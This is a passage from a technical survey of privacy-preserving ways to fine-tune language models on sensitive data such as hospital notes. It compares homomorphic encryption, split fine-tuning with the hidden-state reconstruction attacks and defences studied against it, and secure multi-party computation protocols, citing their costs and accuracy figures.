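| *SecP-Tuning* | One server | It follows the protocol | An honest majority |
| HE-OFT, by Kanpak and colleagues | The server and some members, too few to decrypt | They follow the protocol | Secure encryption, plus enough noise in each decryption |
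| HE-OFT, second proof | Some members, too few to decrypt | They may do anything | An honest server, and well-formed messages that HE-OFT has no means of enforcing |

HE-OFT's encryption relies on the difficulty of a problem called ring learning with errors. Roughly, an attacker has to solve a system of equations whose answers contain small random errors. In November 2026 an AI model at Anthropic found a new quantum attack on some versions of this problem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the attack needs vastly more computation against the current US standards than older attacks, which are already far out of reach. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers, but the panel expects the quantum attack to get better. Such improvements matter more for medical notes than for most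 data, because a provider could store the encrypted file today and decrypt it decades later, when the notes may still be sensitive.

Random shares don't have this weakness, because a single share reveals nothing about the number, no matter how much computing power an attacker has. Protocols that use them rely instead on the people holding the shares not to combine them.

The assumption that servers don't collude depends on the companies that run them, and cryptography can't enforce it. Two operators who compare their shares leave no trace in the protocol's messages, and a court could order both to hand over what they hold.

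**A trusted dealer.** VeilTune multiplies hidden numbers using specially prepared random values that a dealer distributes in advance. The dealer therefore knows the masks that cover the hospital's data. If it gave them to the provider, the provider could unmask the data.

**Honest behaviour.** Lindell shows how much security can depend on honest behaviour, using a protocol called oblivious transfer. The sender has two secret bits, and the receiver is supposed to learn one of them without the sender finding out which. The receiver prepares two numbers and must generate one of them in a way that keeps it from unlocking the matching bit. A receiver that breaks this rule learns both bits, and the sender can't detect it. The proof of security for honest-but-curious parties is still valid, but it doesn't cover a receiver that departs from the protocol.

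Such a proof can be enough when the parties broadly trust each other and want to be sure that no record of the data exists elsewhere. For example, a hospital may trust its provider today but worry about a subpoena or a stolen backup next year. If the stored messages reveal nothing, neither event exposes the hospital's notes. The proof gives no protection against an engineer who changes the training software, because that engineer is a malicious attacker.

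The implementation also has to meet the proof's conditions, and HE-OFT's doesn't yet. Members add random noise to their part of each decryption to hide information about the key and the other members' data. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation adds far less noise than the proof requires. At the settings they measured, the required amount would have drowned out the answer. They warn that a member who sent the same query many times could average the noise away and attack the key.

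### Inputs chosen to extract information

A party can follow every instruction in a protocol and still choose its inputs. Xie and colleagues consider a customer who adds public sentences to its training batches to see how the provider's adapter responds to them. Under their definition, the customer learns nothing from this, because the simulator has to work for every dataset, including a specially designed one, and the customer receives no output.

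The trick does work against some other protocols, including SecP-Tuning, that return logits or hidden states to the customer during training, because the customer can use these values to fit a close copy of the adapter. The protocols' security proofs remain valid because their definitions allow the customer to see these values. Comparing two "provably secure" protocols therefore requires checking what each ideal functionality reveals.

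VeilTune's definition is weaker against a provider that does the same. The provider supplies θ_0, which includes the matrix A. In the one-token example, it could choose A so that hA copies 16 particular entries of the hidden state instead of 16 random mixtures. In a longer job, it could start with an adapter already trained to memorize text. Neither choice violates the definition, which lets the provider learn θ_T regardless of θ_0. Starting from random weights that both parties help generate would prevent this.

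### When the size of the dataset is secret

A hospital might want to hide how many patients it treated for a rare disease, or a manufacturer might want to hide how many accident reports it has. Standard definitions don't protect this number. VeilTune reveals the length of every example, and therefore how many there are. HE-OFT publishes how many examples each member has, and its proof against misbehaving members compares only datasets of equal size, because an attacker could otherwise tell them apart by counting the examples.

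Cryptographers long believed that a secure protocol had to reveal the sizes of its inputs. In *Hiding the Input-Size in Secure Two-Party Computation*, Lindell, Nissim and Orlandi proved that this is only partly true, at least when the parties are honest but curious. For some tasks, such as finding the entries that two lists have in common, no protocol can hide the sizes of both inputs, because the messages would have to stay short however long the lists were, and these tasks need messages that grow with the lists. But when a computation's output has a fixed length, a protocol can always hide the size of one party's input. Fine-tuning meets this condition, since the adapter is the same size after 500 examples or 50,000. The size of the provider's input is already public, so only the customer's needs to be hidden.

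One party encrypts its input and sends it to the party whose data size is secret. That party computes the result under encryption and sends back a reply whose length doesn't depend on its data. In fine-tuning, the provider would send its encrypted adapter to the hospital, and the hospital would do all the training under encryption on its own machines, which defeats the purpose of hosting. An observer who timed the hospital's reply might also guess the size of its data, a risk that Lindell and colleagues leave aside.

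The customer can hide the size of its dataset by padding it. A hospital with 500 notes could add 500 dummy examples that don't count toward the loss, so that the provider learns only that it has at most 1,000 notes. The hospital has to choose the maximum in advance and pay for training on the dummies. The provider can still charge by the token because it knows the padded length.

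## Keeping part of the model on the customer's side

A hospital that lacks the GPUs to train a whole language model may still own a computer that can run a few of its layers. In split fine-tuning, the hospital runs the first layers on its own machine and the provider runs the large middle part, so the provider receives hidden states instead of discharge notes. Both sides do ordinary arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, so training runs at close to normal speed. But a provider that knows the base model can usually reconstruct the notes from the hidden states.

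### One training step

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks*, illustrate the arrangement with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks of layers. The customer holds the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, and the first two blocks. The provider holds the next 28. The last two blocks and the step that produces the logits are back with the customer. One training step then goes like this:

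1. The hospital runs a batch of notes and codes through its first layers and sends the resulting hidden states, h₁, to the provider.
2. The provider runs h₁ through the middle layers and sends back new hidden states, h₂.
3. The hospital runs h₂ through the last layers and computes the loss from its own labels. It then sends the provider g₂, the gradient of the loss with respect to h₂.
4. The provider carries the gradient back through the middle layers, updates any adapter weights there, and returns g₁, the gradient with respect to h₁.
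5. The hospital uses these gradients to update its own layers.

The provider sees all four blocks of numbers that cross the network. It receives h₁ and g₂ from the hospital and computes h₂ and g₁ itself. Each block has one row of 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the four blocks total about 33 kilobytes per token, or 16 megabytes per epoch for a 500-token note.

### Where the labels sit

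*A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a three-part split. In the simpler two-part split, the customer holds only the first layers and sends its labels along with h₁, and the provider computes the loss. This halves the traffic but reveals the billing codes to the provider.

Sharing the labels with the provider can reveal the notes as well as the codes. When a language model trains on running text, the label for each token is the next token, so the labels are the text itself, shifted by one place. If the hospital computes the loss over whole notes, the provider can read the notes from the labels. If it computes the loss only over the codes, as supervised fine-tuning usually does, the labels reveal only the codes.

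Some schemes let the provider run the last layers while the labels stay with the customer. In *SAP* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends the model's output to the customer, who returns the gradient with respect to that output. But if the output consists of logits and the customer uses the standard loss, the provider can work out each label from the signs in that gradient. *SAP* tests attacks that try to recover the text or infer the writer's gender, but not this one.

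### Why hidden states are not encryption

Encryption depends on a secret key, but the hospital's first layers have none, because the provider supplied their weights or anyone can download them. The provider can't simply run the layers backwards, but it can run them forwards on any text and compare the outputs with what the hospital sent.

If the hospital keeps only the embedding table, the provider can look up each vector in its own copy of the table to find the token. Shen and colleagues recovered every token this way.

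With more layers, each hidden state also depends on the tokens before it, but in a model that reads from left to right it doesn't depend on the tokens after it. The provider can therefore recover the note one token at a time. It tries all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary as the first token, keeps the one whose hidden state matches, and moves on to the second. A 500-token note takes at most 16 million trials. The match is exact at the start of LoRA training, when the adapter has no effect yet, and stays exact if the hospital freezes its layers. Otherwise the hospital's weights slowly drift from the provider's copy.

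Published attacks still work after some drift. In one kind, the provider guesses the text, computes the guess's hidden states, and adjusts the guess until those states resemble the real ones. In another, the provider runs public text through its copy of the first layers and trains a small network, called a decoder, to recover the text from the resulting hidden states.

Chen and colleagues trained such a decoder on news articles in which they had replaced names, dates and other sensitive details with similar ones chosen at random. It scored 96 out of 100 at recovering text from the original articles, including details it had never seen. A decoder trained on articles with those details blanked out scored 74. So to recover patients' names, a provider needs to train its decoder on text that contains names, but they don't have to be the patients' names.

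The attacks become harder when the customer keeps more layers. With RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, Shen and colleagues' attack missed 20% of the tokens when the customer held two blocks and 59% when the customer held six. But RoBERTa is a favourable case for privacy. Chen and colleagues found that models of its type leak less than Llama 2 or ChatGLM3, on which a decoder scored above 90 at shallow layers.

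### Attacking from both directions

The provider can also try to recover the labels from the gradient g₂, which the hospital computed from them. Using h₂ and a pretrained copy of the last layers, it guesses some labels, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until that gradient matches g₂.

Chen and colleagues' attack, BiSR, uses both sources. A decoder drafts the text from h₁, gradient matching corrects the draft, and 800 rounds of hidden-state matching refine it. They tested the attack on Llama 2 7B with six blocks on the customer's side. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording the attacker recovered in the right order, where 100 is a perfect copy.

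| What the provider uses | News | Code | Maths problems | Everyday physics | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, decoder only | 95.7 | 65.1 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 95.9 |
| Hidden states, decoder and matching | 98.7 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 98.1 |
| Gradient matching only | 80.2 | 84.9 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 74.4 |
| Both together (BiSR) | 99.6 | 92.6 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 98.5 |

The decoder was trained on news, so it did worst on program code, and the gradients helped most there. In the hospital's job, if the loss covers only the billing codes, the gradients would mainly reveal those codes, and the notes would leak through the hidden states.

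BiSR assumes that fine-tuning changes a model only a little. To test this assumption, Chen and colleagues trained the customer's layers on code for 24,000 steps before the attack began. BiSR scored 95 with this extra training and 93 without it. Using only Llama 2's weights, it also scored 96 against Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2.

Newer models leak just as much. In *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran BiSR on Llama 3 and Ministral 3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The attack recovered 95% to 100% of the words in banking requests, service enquiries and counselling dialogues. Their attacker is stronger than Chen's because it also knows the current weights of the customer's layers.

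They also tried the much cruder method of running h₂ through a copy of the last layers and reading off the predicted next tokens. On the counselling dialogues, this alone recovered 65% to 71% of the words. The share rose during training because fine-tuning teaches the model to predict this text.

### Defences and their price

SAP adds random noise to each token's vector and then replaces the result with the vector of the nearest real token. In effect, the customer swaps some words for others with similar vectors before sending the text. Words that matter more to the task get less noise. On financial news with RoBERTa, uniform noise made the attack miss 39% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 6.2 points. Adding less noise to the important words raised the share missed to 50% and reduced the accuracy loss to 2.7 points.

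Shen and colleagues' main result is that the attack misses 65% of the tokens while accuracy on film reviews falls by about one point. The 65% figure matches a test with six blocks on the customer's side, where the attack already missed 59% without any noise, so most of the protection came from the extra blocks. Noise does far more damage when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing a category. On a question-answering test, Llama 3 8B scored 82.7 without noise, 67.8 with the lightest noise and 10.6 with the heaviest.

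*PrivTune* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) chooses the noise more carefully. For each token, the customer computes a shift that moves its vector away from its closest neighbours and towards tokens three steps away (neighbours of neighbours of neighbours). A cap on the size of the shift protects the model's accuracy. The customer then draws random noise centred on that shift, again with less for important words. With RoBERTa on film reviews, the attacks succeeded 10% of the time, and accuracy fell by 3.3 points. With Llama 3, a similar level of protection reduced accuracy more, from 96.3% to 89.8%, as the attack's success rate dropped from 83% to 8%.

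The theoretical case for both protocols rests on dχ-privacy, a relaxed form of differential privacy that limits how well an observer can distinguish two words with similar vectors. The limit can be very loose. At SAP's strongest setting for Llama 3, if two words' vectors lie 0.1 apart, the limit still allows one to be up to e⁵⁰ times likelier than the other to produce a given output. The standard proof also assumes that the customer draws noise in the same way for every word. SAP varies the amount of noise with the word's importance, and PrivTune varies both the amount and the centre, so the proof doesn't carry over as it stands. The percentages measure only how the protocols did against particular attacks. Liu, Han and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know how the customer makes the noise, which is hard to maintain for a published method.

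Shi and colleagues prove no privacy guarantee for their GuardedTuning designs and report only how well they resist the BiSR attack. In the "online" version, both sides round most of the numbers they send to one of 256 levels, which makes the data less precise and reduces traffic. The customer also adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the statistical dependence between its input and the hidden states it sends. Rounding protects the first batches, before the penalty has had time to take effect.

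On two OPT models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, this cut BiSR's scores during training from 85–94 to 28–47. Traffic fell by up to 73.7%, and one job with the smaller model went from 326 to 86 gigabytes. Accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points in seven of eight comparisons with undefended split training, and by 2.2 points in the eighth.

The other two designs protect more and cost more:

- **Gradient-free.** The customer trains only the last layers, so no gradients cross the network and gradient matching is impossible. BiSR's hidden-state attack scored 24 to 44. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 4.3 points, and on one test the tuned model was barely better than the untuned one.
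- **Offline.** The provider gives the customer a shrunken copy of the middle layers, and the customer does all the training at home. The provider sees nothing of the training data, but it reveals more of its model. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 3.8 points.

A score of 40 is hard to interpret for medical notes because the recovered words could be mostly "the" and "patient", or they could include the diagnosis.

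### When the attacker adapts

A defence often looks stronger than it is when tested against an attack designed before it existed. Chen and colleagues trained several decoders on hidden states with different amounts of noise, and a small network to weight them. They also had the provider read the hidden states three blocks later, within its own part of the model. Training on noisy data teaches the model to filter out noise, so the provider's layers remove some of it before the decoders are applied.

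With the lightest noise tested on hidden states, an ordinary decoder scored 32, while the noise-trained decoder scored 55, or 76 when combined with gradient matching. The heaviest noise made the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error on test text, more than eight times as high, yet the combined attack still scored 56. The noise is added to h₁ but not to g₂, which the hospital still computes from the true labels.

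Jin and colleagues argue that adding noise conflicts with how language models work, because the noise must be weak enough for the model to predict the next token, and a model that can do that can also decode the text. They also tested NoPeek, which Shi and colleagues adapted for their penalty. BiSR recovered at least 89% of the words in nine of twelve tests, and in the other three the training had ruined the model. GuardedTuning measures dependence differently and adds rounding, so it may do better, but nobody has shown that it withstands an attack designed to break it.

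In PrivPair, Jin and colleagues' own defence, a small private network on the customer's machine distorts h₁ so that the provider's copy of the model can't use it, and a second private network repairs what the provider sends back. With this defence, BiSR recovered between 0% and 27% of the words, while accuracy fell by at most 4.5 points and training took about 40% longer. But BiSR's decoder was trained only on undistorted hidden states, because the attacker had no access to the distorting network. A provider that already knew some of the hospital's text, such as a standard form, could pair it with the distorted hidden states and train a new decoder. PrivPair has no privacy theorem either.

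### Speed and remaining gaps

The great advantage of splitting is that it takes little time, traffic or customer hardware. In Liu, Han and colleagues' test, fine-tuning Llama 3 for one epoch on film reviews took about eight and a half minutes and 2 gigabytes of traffic, while VeilTune needed 22.6 gigabytes for a single step in one test. Jin and colleagues ran the customer's part of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a small computer board with 8 gigabytes of memory.

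In exchange, the customer accepts the risk that someone will find a better attack. The provider can store every h₁ and g₂ it receives and attack them again years later, and the customer can't take them back. BiSR shows how quickly attacks can improve. It scored 93 on code against Llama 2, where an earlier hidden-state attack scored 54.

All these tests assume an honest-but-curious provider. A malicious provider could return forged gradients that train the customer's first layers to produce hidden states that are easy to decode. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a version that sends correct gradients for any decoy examples the customer uses to detect forgery, and forged gradients for the rest. Researchers developed these attacks for conventional models, so it is unclear how well they work on language models. A customer that freezes its first layers would be immune to these attacks because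 it never applies the returned gradients.

After split training, each side holds only part of the tuned model, so neither can run it alone. Every later query must also cross the network as hidden states, with the same risk of reconstruction. The provider takes a risk too, because a customer can use the outputs it receives in SAP to copy the provider's adapter. In a three-part split, the customer computes the loss itself, so the provider can't invent a training curve, but it could still run a cheaper middle section than the one the customer paid for.

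In federated fine-tuning, which You, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe in *PriFFT*, each data owner trains a copy of the model locally and sends only weight updates to a server, which combines them. Those updates can still reveal training data, and each owner needs the model's weights and enough hardware to train the model.

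## Secure multi-party computation: training on secret shares

Secure multi-party computation, or MPC, lets two computers train a model on numbers that neither of them can read. Each computer holds one piece of every number, and a single piece is random noise. This prevents the provider from testing its guesses about a note against the hidden states, as it could in split fine-tuning. However, the two computers have to exchange messages for almost every operation except addition, which adds network traffic.

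### Splitting a number in two

Suppose the hospital wants to hide the number 7. To keep the example small, let all arithmetic wrap around at 100, so that 107 becomes 7. The hospital draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 60, and keeps it. It sends the provider 47, since 60 + 47 = 107, which wraps around to 7. Cryptographers call 60 and 47 additive shares of 7.

The provider learns nothing about the secret from the 47. If the secret is 7, the hospital drew 60. If it is 8, the hospital drew 61, and if it is 99, the hospital drew 52. The hospital was equally likely to draw any of these numbers, so seeing the share makes no secret more or less plausible. Real systems wrap around at 2⁶⁴ instead of 100, which matches the 64-bit numbers that processors handle natively.

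Adding two secrets takes no messages. Suppose the hospital and the provider hold 12 and 93 as shares of a second secret, 5. The hospital adds its own shares, 60 + 12 = 72, and the provider adds 47 + 93 = 140, which wraps to 40. The new shares, 72 and 40, add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of 7 and 5. Multiplying a secret by a public number also takes no messages, since each party multiplies its own share by that number.

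It matters whether the base model is public because most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying hidden states by weights. If both parties know the weights, they can do all of this arithmetic on their own shares without exchanging anything. Some designers build models to take advantage of this. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system that won one track of iDASH 2026, a privacy and security competition. Its model does only this kind of arithmetic on the customer's secret drug molecule and uses most of its capacity to process the protein, which is public. Predictions took less than 10 milliseconds on average.

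### Multiplying two secrets

Multiplying two secrets is harder because part of the product is the hospital's share of one number times the provider's share of the other, which neither can compute alone. Donald Beaver published the standard solution in 1991. A third party, called the dealer, picks random numbers a and b in advance, computes c = ab, and gives each party a share of all three. The numbers a, b and c are called a Beaver triple.

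Take x = 7 and y = 5, with the triple a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12:

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y. They exchange the results and add them up, so both now see x − a = 4 and y − b = 1.
2. Since x = a + 4 and y = b + 1, the product is ab + 4b + a + 4, or 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.
3. Neither party knows a, b or c, so each does this sum on its shares, and one of them adds the final 4. Say the hospital holds 60, 81 and 35 as its shares of a, b and c, and the provider holds 43, 23 and 77. The hospital gets 35 + 4 × 81 + 60 + 4 = 423, or 23. The provider gets 77 + 4 × 23 + 43 = 212, or 12. These are shares of 35.

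Both parties saw the 4, but it reveals nothing about x, because the dealer could have chosen any value of a. This holds only if the parties use each mask once. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) points out that a reused mask cancels when someone subtracts one opened value from the other. If a = 3 also masked a second secret, 9, the parties would open 4 and then 6, and both would learn that the secrets differ by 2.

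Every multiplication uses up a fresh triple, and a training run needs billions. The triples don't depend on the data, so the dealer can make them before training starts, in the offline phase. In the online phase, each multiplication takes one round of messages, in which each party sends two numbers. The parties can do millions of independent multiplications in the same round, so the number of rounds depends on the longest chain of operations that must run one after another.

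### Fractions and the errors they cause

Shares are whole numbers, but a language model's weights and hidden states are mostly fractions. Protocols usually handle this with fixed-point encoding, which multiplies each number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, and rounds the result. One half becomes 32,768, and the smallest positive number the system can represent is about 0.000015.

When the parties multiply two encoded numbers, the product contains the factor 65,536 twice, so they have to divide it out once. They can do this without exchanging messages if each party drops the last 16 bits of its own share. This local truncation nearly always works.

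Dropping digits from each share separately gives a wrong answer when the sum of the shares wraps around. Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 10,000, with numbers running from −5,000 to 4,999, and each party drops the last two digits of its share. If the secret is 350, the answer should be 3 or 4. The shares 4,120 and −3,770 become 41 and −37, which add up to 4. But the shares could also be −4,900 and −4,750, which add up to −9,650 and wrap around to 350. After truncation they are −49 and −47, and their sum, −96, no longer wraps, so the answer is off by about 100. This happens for roughly 350 of the 10,000 possible first shares, so the error would occur twice as often for a secret twice as large.

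For a 64-bit system with 16 fractional bits, Xie and colleagues estimate that a product whose true value is x fails with probability about |x| · 2⁻³¹. That is about one failure in two billion for a product near 1, and one in two million for a product near 1,000. A failure shifts the result by about four billion.

*CrypTen* (2021), the framework on which both VeilTune and SecP-Tuning run, skips the correction, so its results are occasionally wrong. This is reasonable for a small model, but *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020) found that the errors became a real problem in a run with more than 7 billion secure multiplications. Its remedy was to keep only 10 to 12 bits for fractions and to truncate as seldom as possible. Using fewer bits makes failures rarer but every number less precise. Exact truncation protocols avoid these errors but add messages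 to every multiplication.

### Why a comparison costs more than a product

A share doesn't show whether the secret is positive or negative. The sign is the top bit of the sum of the two shares, and that bit depends on the carries from all the bits below. To compute it, the parties convert their shares into shares of individual bits and add them with a Boolean circuit, which needs a Beaver-style exchange at each level. According to *SecP-Tuning*, comparing two 64-bit secrets takes seven rounds and 3,456 bits of traffic. That is more than ten times the traffic of a multiplication, while an addition needs none.

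Running a language model requires many such decisions. GELU, a function that many models apply between two matrix multiplications, is nearly zero for very negative inputs, nearly equal to its input for large ones, and curved in between. Computing it on shares requires determining which part of the curve applies, without revealing the answer, and then evaluating a polynomial. Softmax takes more computation because it requires finding the largest score in a row, subtracting it from every score, raising e to the power of each result, and dividing by the total. CrypTen's standard version computes the exponential with eight squarings and the division with ten rounds of successive approximation. In attention, each token has a score for every other token, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

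Matrix multiplications take most of the time on an ordinary GPU, but very little of it on secret shares when the weights are public. Xie and colleagues measured a training step built from CrypTen's standard operators and found that matrix multiplications made up 9% of the traffic. Softmax, GELU and LayerNorm, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, made up nearly all the rest.

### What training adds

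Most research on MPC for language models concerns inference, where the model only answers queries. Training also requires computing the derivative of every operation and running the optimizer that turns gradients into updates. *SecP-Tuning* measures one step of full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-Large with 512-token inputs and CrypTen's standard operators. The step took about 10 minutes on a 3-gigabit network and generated 970 gigabytes of traffic: 260 in the forward pass, 691 in the backward pass and 19 in the optimizer.

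Training also produces numbers that the standard operators can't handle. CrypTen's inverse square root is accurate only for inputs between about 0.1 and 100. LayerNorm applies it to inputs well above 100, because a few positions in a pretrained model's hidden states are always extremely large.

The Adam optimizer needs precision for very small numbers. For every trained weight, it keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides each update by the square root of that average. A gradient of 0.001 has a square of 0.000001, which is too small to represent with 16 fraction bits. The system stores it as zero, and the update becomes enormous. When Xie and colleagues trained on film reviews, 91% of these averages were too small to represent.

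The third difficulty is that errors persist in training. A truncation failure during inference spoils one answer, but during training it enters Adam's running averages and distorts every later update. Adam keeps 99.9% of its old average of squared gradients at each step, so a corrupted value would take about 700 steps to fade by half, which is longer than the 100 or 150 steps of the runs described below.

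### SecP-Tuning: avoiding the backward pass

*SecP-Tuning* (ICLR 2026) avoids these problems by never computing a gradient. The customer trains a prompt, a block of 50 made-up token vectors put in front of every input, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The customer splits its input vectors into shares and sends one share to each of two servers run by companies that must not collude. The model's developer splits its secret weights between the same two servers. The servers run the model on the shares and return shares of the output, which the customer adds up to get the logits. The customer then computes the loss on its own machine, in the clear, and adjusts the prompt by trial and error. An algorithm called CMA-ES proposes 20 variations of the prompt, the servers run the model on each one, and the algorithm proposes 20 new ones near those with the lowest loss. The algorithm varies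 only 500 numbers to keep the search manageable, and a fixed random matrix expands these into the full prompt.

The protocol also replaces softmax in the attention layers with an approximation based on cosines, which are surprisingly cheap on shares. The dealer hands out shares of a random number t and of sin t and cos t. The servers open δ = x + t, which reveals nothing about x, and use the school formula

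cos x = cos δ · cos t + sin δ · sin t

Both servers know δ, so each can multiply its shares of cos t and sin t by public numbers. Computing the cosine takes one round of communication. With 512-token inputs, this cut the traffic of a forward pass from 205 to 57 gigabytes.

The arrangement suits a customer without GPUs. On SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset of film-review sentences, the customer uploaded 12 kilobytes per query and downloaded half a kilobyte, while the servers exchanged terabytes. The customer also keeps the finished prompt, so the provider can't search it for traces of the data. But the customer sees logits at every step, and if the protocol is training a provider's adapter, those logits are enough for the customer to copy it.

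Learning by trial and error is also slow, since the search may use up to 8,000 forward passes. SecP-Tuning did better than full fine-tuning on SST-2 but worse on several other tasks.

### VeilTune: the whole step on shares

Xie and colleagues describe VeilTune, which they published in November 2026, as the first protocol to fine-tune a pretrained language model with backpropagation entirely in MPC. The customer and the provider do the computing themselves, and the dealer is the only outside server.

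The experiments use RoBERTa-Large, which has 24 blocks, with a rank-4 adapter on the last eight. The base weights are public, so the customer runs the first 16 blocks on its own machine in plaintext. It then splits the resulting hidden states into shares, and the two parties jointly compute the last eight blocks, the loss, the gradients and the Adam update. Only the final adapter is reconstructed, and only the provider sees it.

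**Token packing** avoids computing on padding. GPUs usually pad the sentences in a batch to the same length, and on shares each padding token would take as much work as a real one. VeilTune instead joins the batch's real tokens into one long row and regroups them by sentence only for attention. This reveals nothing new, because both parties already know the sentence lengths. The classifier reads its answer only at the blank in "It was ___." VeilTune therefore computes the last block's full output for that position only, which saves another 11% of the traffic.

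**Operators built for training** stay accurate across a wide range of input sizes. To compute an inverse square root, for example, the parties write the input v as u · 2ᵉ, with u between ½ and 1, by comparing v with 41 public powers of two. For v = 200, this gives u = 0.78 and e = 8. Two steps of Newton's method find 1/√u, about 1.13, and multiplying by 2⁻⁴ gives 0.0707, which is 1/√200. Neither party learns e, because the comparison results stay secret-shared.

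VeilTune approximates GELU with a polynomial between −4 and 4. Outside that range it uses the input itself above 4 and zero below −4, which is correct to about one part in ten thousand. To compute e to the power of a score, it divides the score by 128, applies a short polynomial that is very accurate near zero, and squares the result seven times. Many of the comparisons only choose between two formulas that nearly agree at the boundary, so the parties can run them on shortened shares. A comparison takes 432 bytes per party on full 64-bit shares and 88 on 16-bit ones.

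Each operator also saves what its derivative will need, so the backward pass consists only of multiplications. The backward pass added about a seventh to the traffic of the forward pass, whereas in SecP-Tuning's measurements of full fine-tuning it used more than twice as much traffic as the forward pass. This smaller overhead weakens the argument for avoiding gradients. Xie and colleagues tested a method that estimates the direction of improvement from two forward passes. It needed 929 steps to come within a point of its final accuracy, compared with 58 for Adam, and used about 24 times as much traffic as Adam.

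Before the Adam update, the parties multiply every gradient by 8,192, because Adam's average of squared gradients is otherwise too small for fixed-point numbers to represent. The scaling makes that average 67 million times larger. Adam divides the scaled gradient by the square root of the scaled average, so the factor cancels and the update is the same. An earlier scaling by 256, during the backward pass, reduced the gradient error from 16% to 0.5%.

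**Skipping spoiled steps in secret** deals with truncation failures. VeilTune keeps the cheap local truncation and accepts that some steps will go wrong. Such a step is easy to spot, since its gradient usually has entries around ten million, and healthy entries are around one or smaller. The parties compare all the entries with a limit of 10 and end up with shares of a single bit o, which is 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it isn't. They then update each stored number w, whose new value would be w′, as

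w + o · (w′ − w)

If o is 0, nothing changes. Neither party ever sees o, so neither knows which steps counted.

In the tests, the largest gradient entry was below 1 in 1,037 of the 1,650 steps and above a million in 532, with only 81 in between, so the exact limit hardly matters. On RTE, a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy was 65.7% with skipping and 52.7% without it, which is barely better than guessing.

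Discarding failed steps wastes more work as the text gets longer. VeilTune discarded about 10% of steps on SST-2, whose sentences average 17 tokens, 40% on RTE and AG News, and half on Yelp reviews, which average 100 tokens. These figures roughly fit a constant failure chance of one in 4,600 per token in the batch. If that held for the hospital's discharge notes, a batch of 32 notes with 500 tokens each would fail about 97% of the time. The hospital could train on one note at a time, which would lower the rate to about 10%, or use exact truncation, which is slower.

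### What it costs to train on 32 sentences

All the tests used 16 training examples per class. Accuracy is the percentage of test examples that the model classified correctly.

| Task | Full fine-tuning | SecP-Tuning | VeilTune | VeilTune's training without encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 85.4 | 88.1 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 91.8 | 85.2 | 90.3 | 92.0 |
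| AG News (news topics) | 86.4 | 81.3 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 58.6 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 66.5 |

The gap between VeilTune and the same training in the clear is small, and on SST-2 it is smaller than the variation between runs with different training examples.

The next table gives the cost of a training run on a fast local network of 3 gigabits per second. Traffic is per party.

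| Task | Full fine-tuning in MPC | SecP-Tuning | VeilTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 65.9 hours, 67.4 TB | 8.8 hours, 14.2 TB | 2.5 hours, 3.9 TB |
| AG News | 75.4 hours, 121.3 TB | 10.4 hours, 19.7 TB | 6.1 hours, 10.7 TB |

SST-2 has two classes, so its training set here is 32 sentences. VeilTune's 3.9 terabytes therefore come to more than 120 gigabytes per sentence, or about 0.8 gigabytes for each of the 150 times a sentence passes through the protocol. The Yelp run also had 32 examples and took 20.5 terabytes, or 640 gigabytes per review.

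GELU accounted for most of the communication, using 15.3 of the 25.9 gigabytes in one SST-2 step. The Adam update used 3.3, softmax 3.1 and the backward pass 2.9. The model computes roughly 16 million GELUs per step, at about a kilobyte each. The Adam update's communication depends only on the size of the adapter, not the length of the text. With 131,072 trained parameters, it comes to about 25 kilobytes per parameter per step, most of it for the 41 comparisons.

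On a slower connection of 200 megabits per second, with a 40-millisecond round trip, the SST-2 run took 27.7 hours and the Yelp run more than five days. Most of this time goes on moving data. Each step needs just over 1,200 rounds before the optimizer starts, and waiting for them accounts for about 48 seconds of an 11-minute step. A customer would therefore benefit more from higher bandwidth than from a closer provider.

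The table's comparison of the protocols is imperfect. Xie and colleagues took SecP-Tuning's performance figures from its own paper, where its designers measured them on their own hardware. More importantly, SecP-Tuning hides the base weights and VeilTune doesn't, so some of VeilTune's advantage comes from running two thirds of the model in plaintext.

Comparisons like this are a general problem in the field. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) examined 62 private inference systems, or 1,891 possible pairs, and found only one pair whose published results they could compare directly. In that pair, one team had rebuilt the other's system.

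### The conditions behind the guarantee

VeilTune's proof shows that neither party learns anything from the run beyond what the leakage profile and its own output allow. A key part of the proof is that the pattern of messages never depends on the secrets. The run is a sequence of multiplications and comparisons whose order and sizes follow from public facts, such as sentence lengths. To keep this pattern fixed, VeilTune finishes a failed step and cancels it with a secret bit. Stopping at the failure would tell both parties when it occurred, and failures are more likely when the hidden numbers are large.

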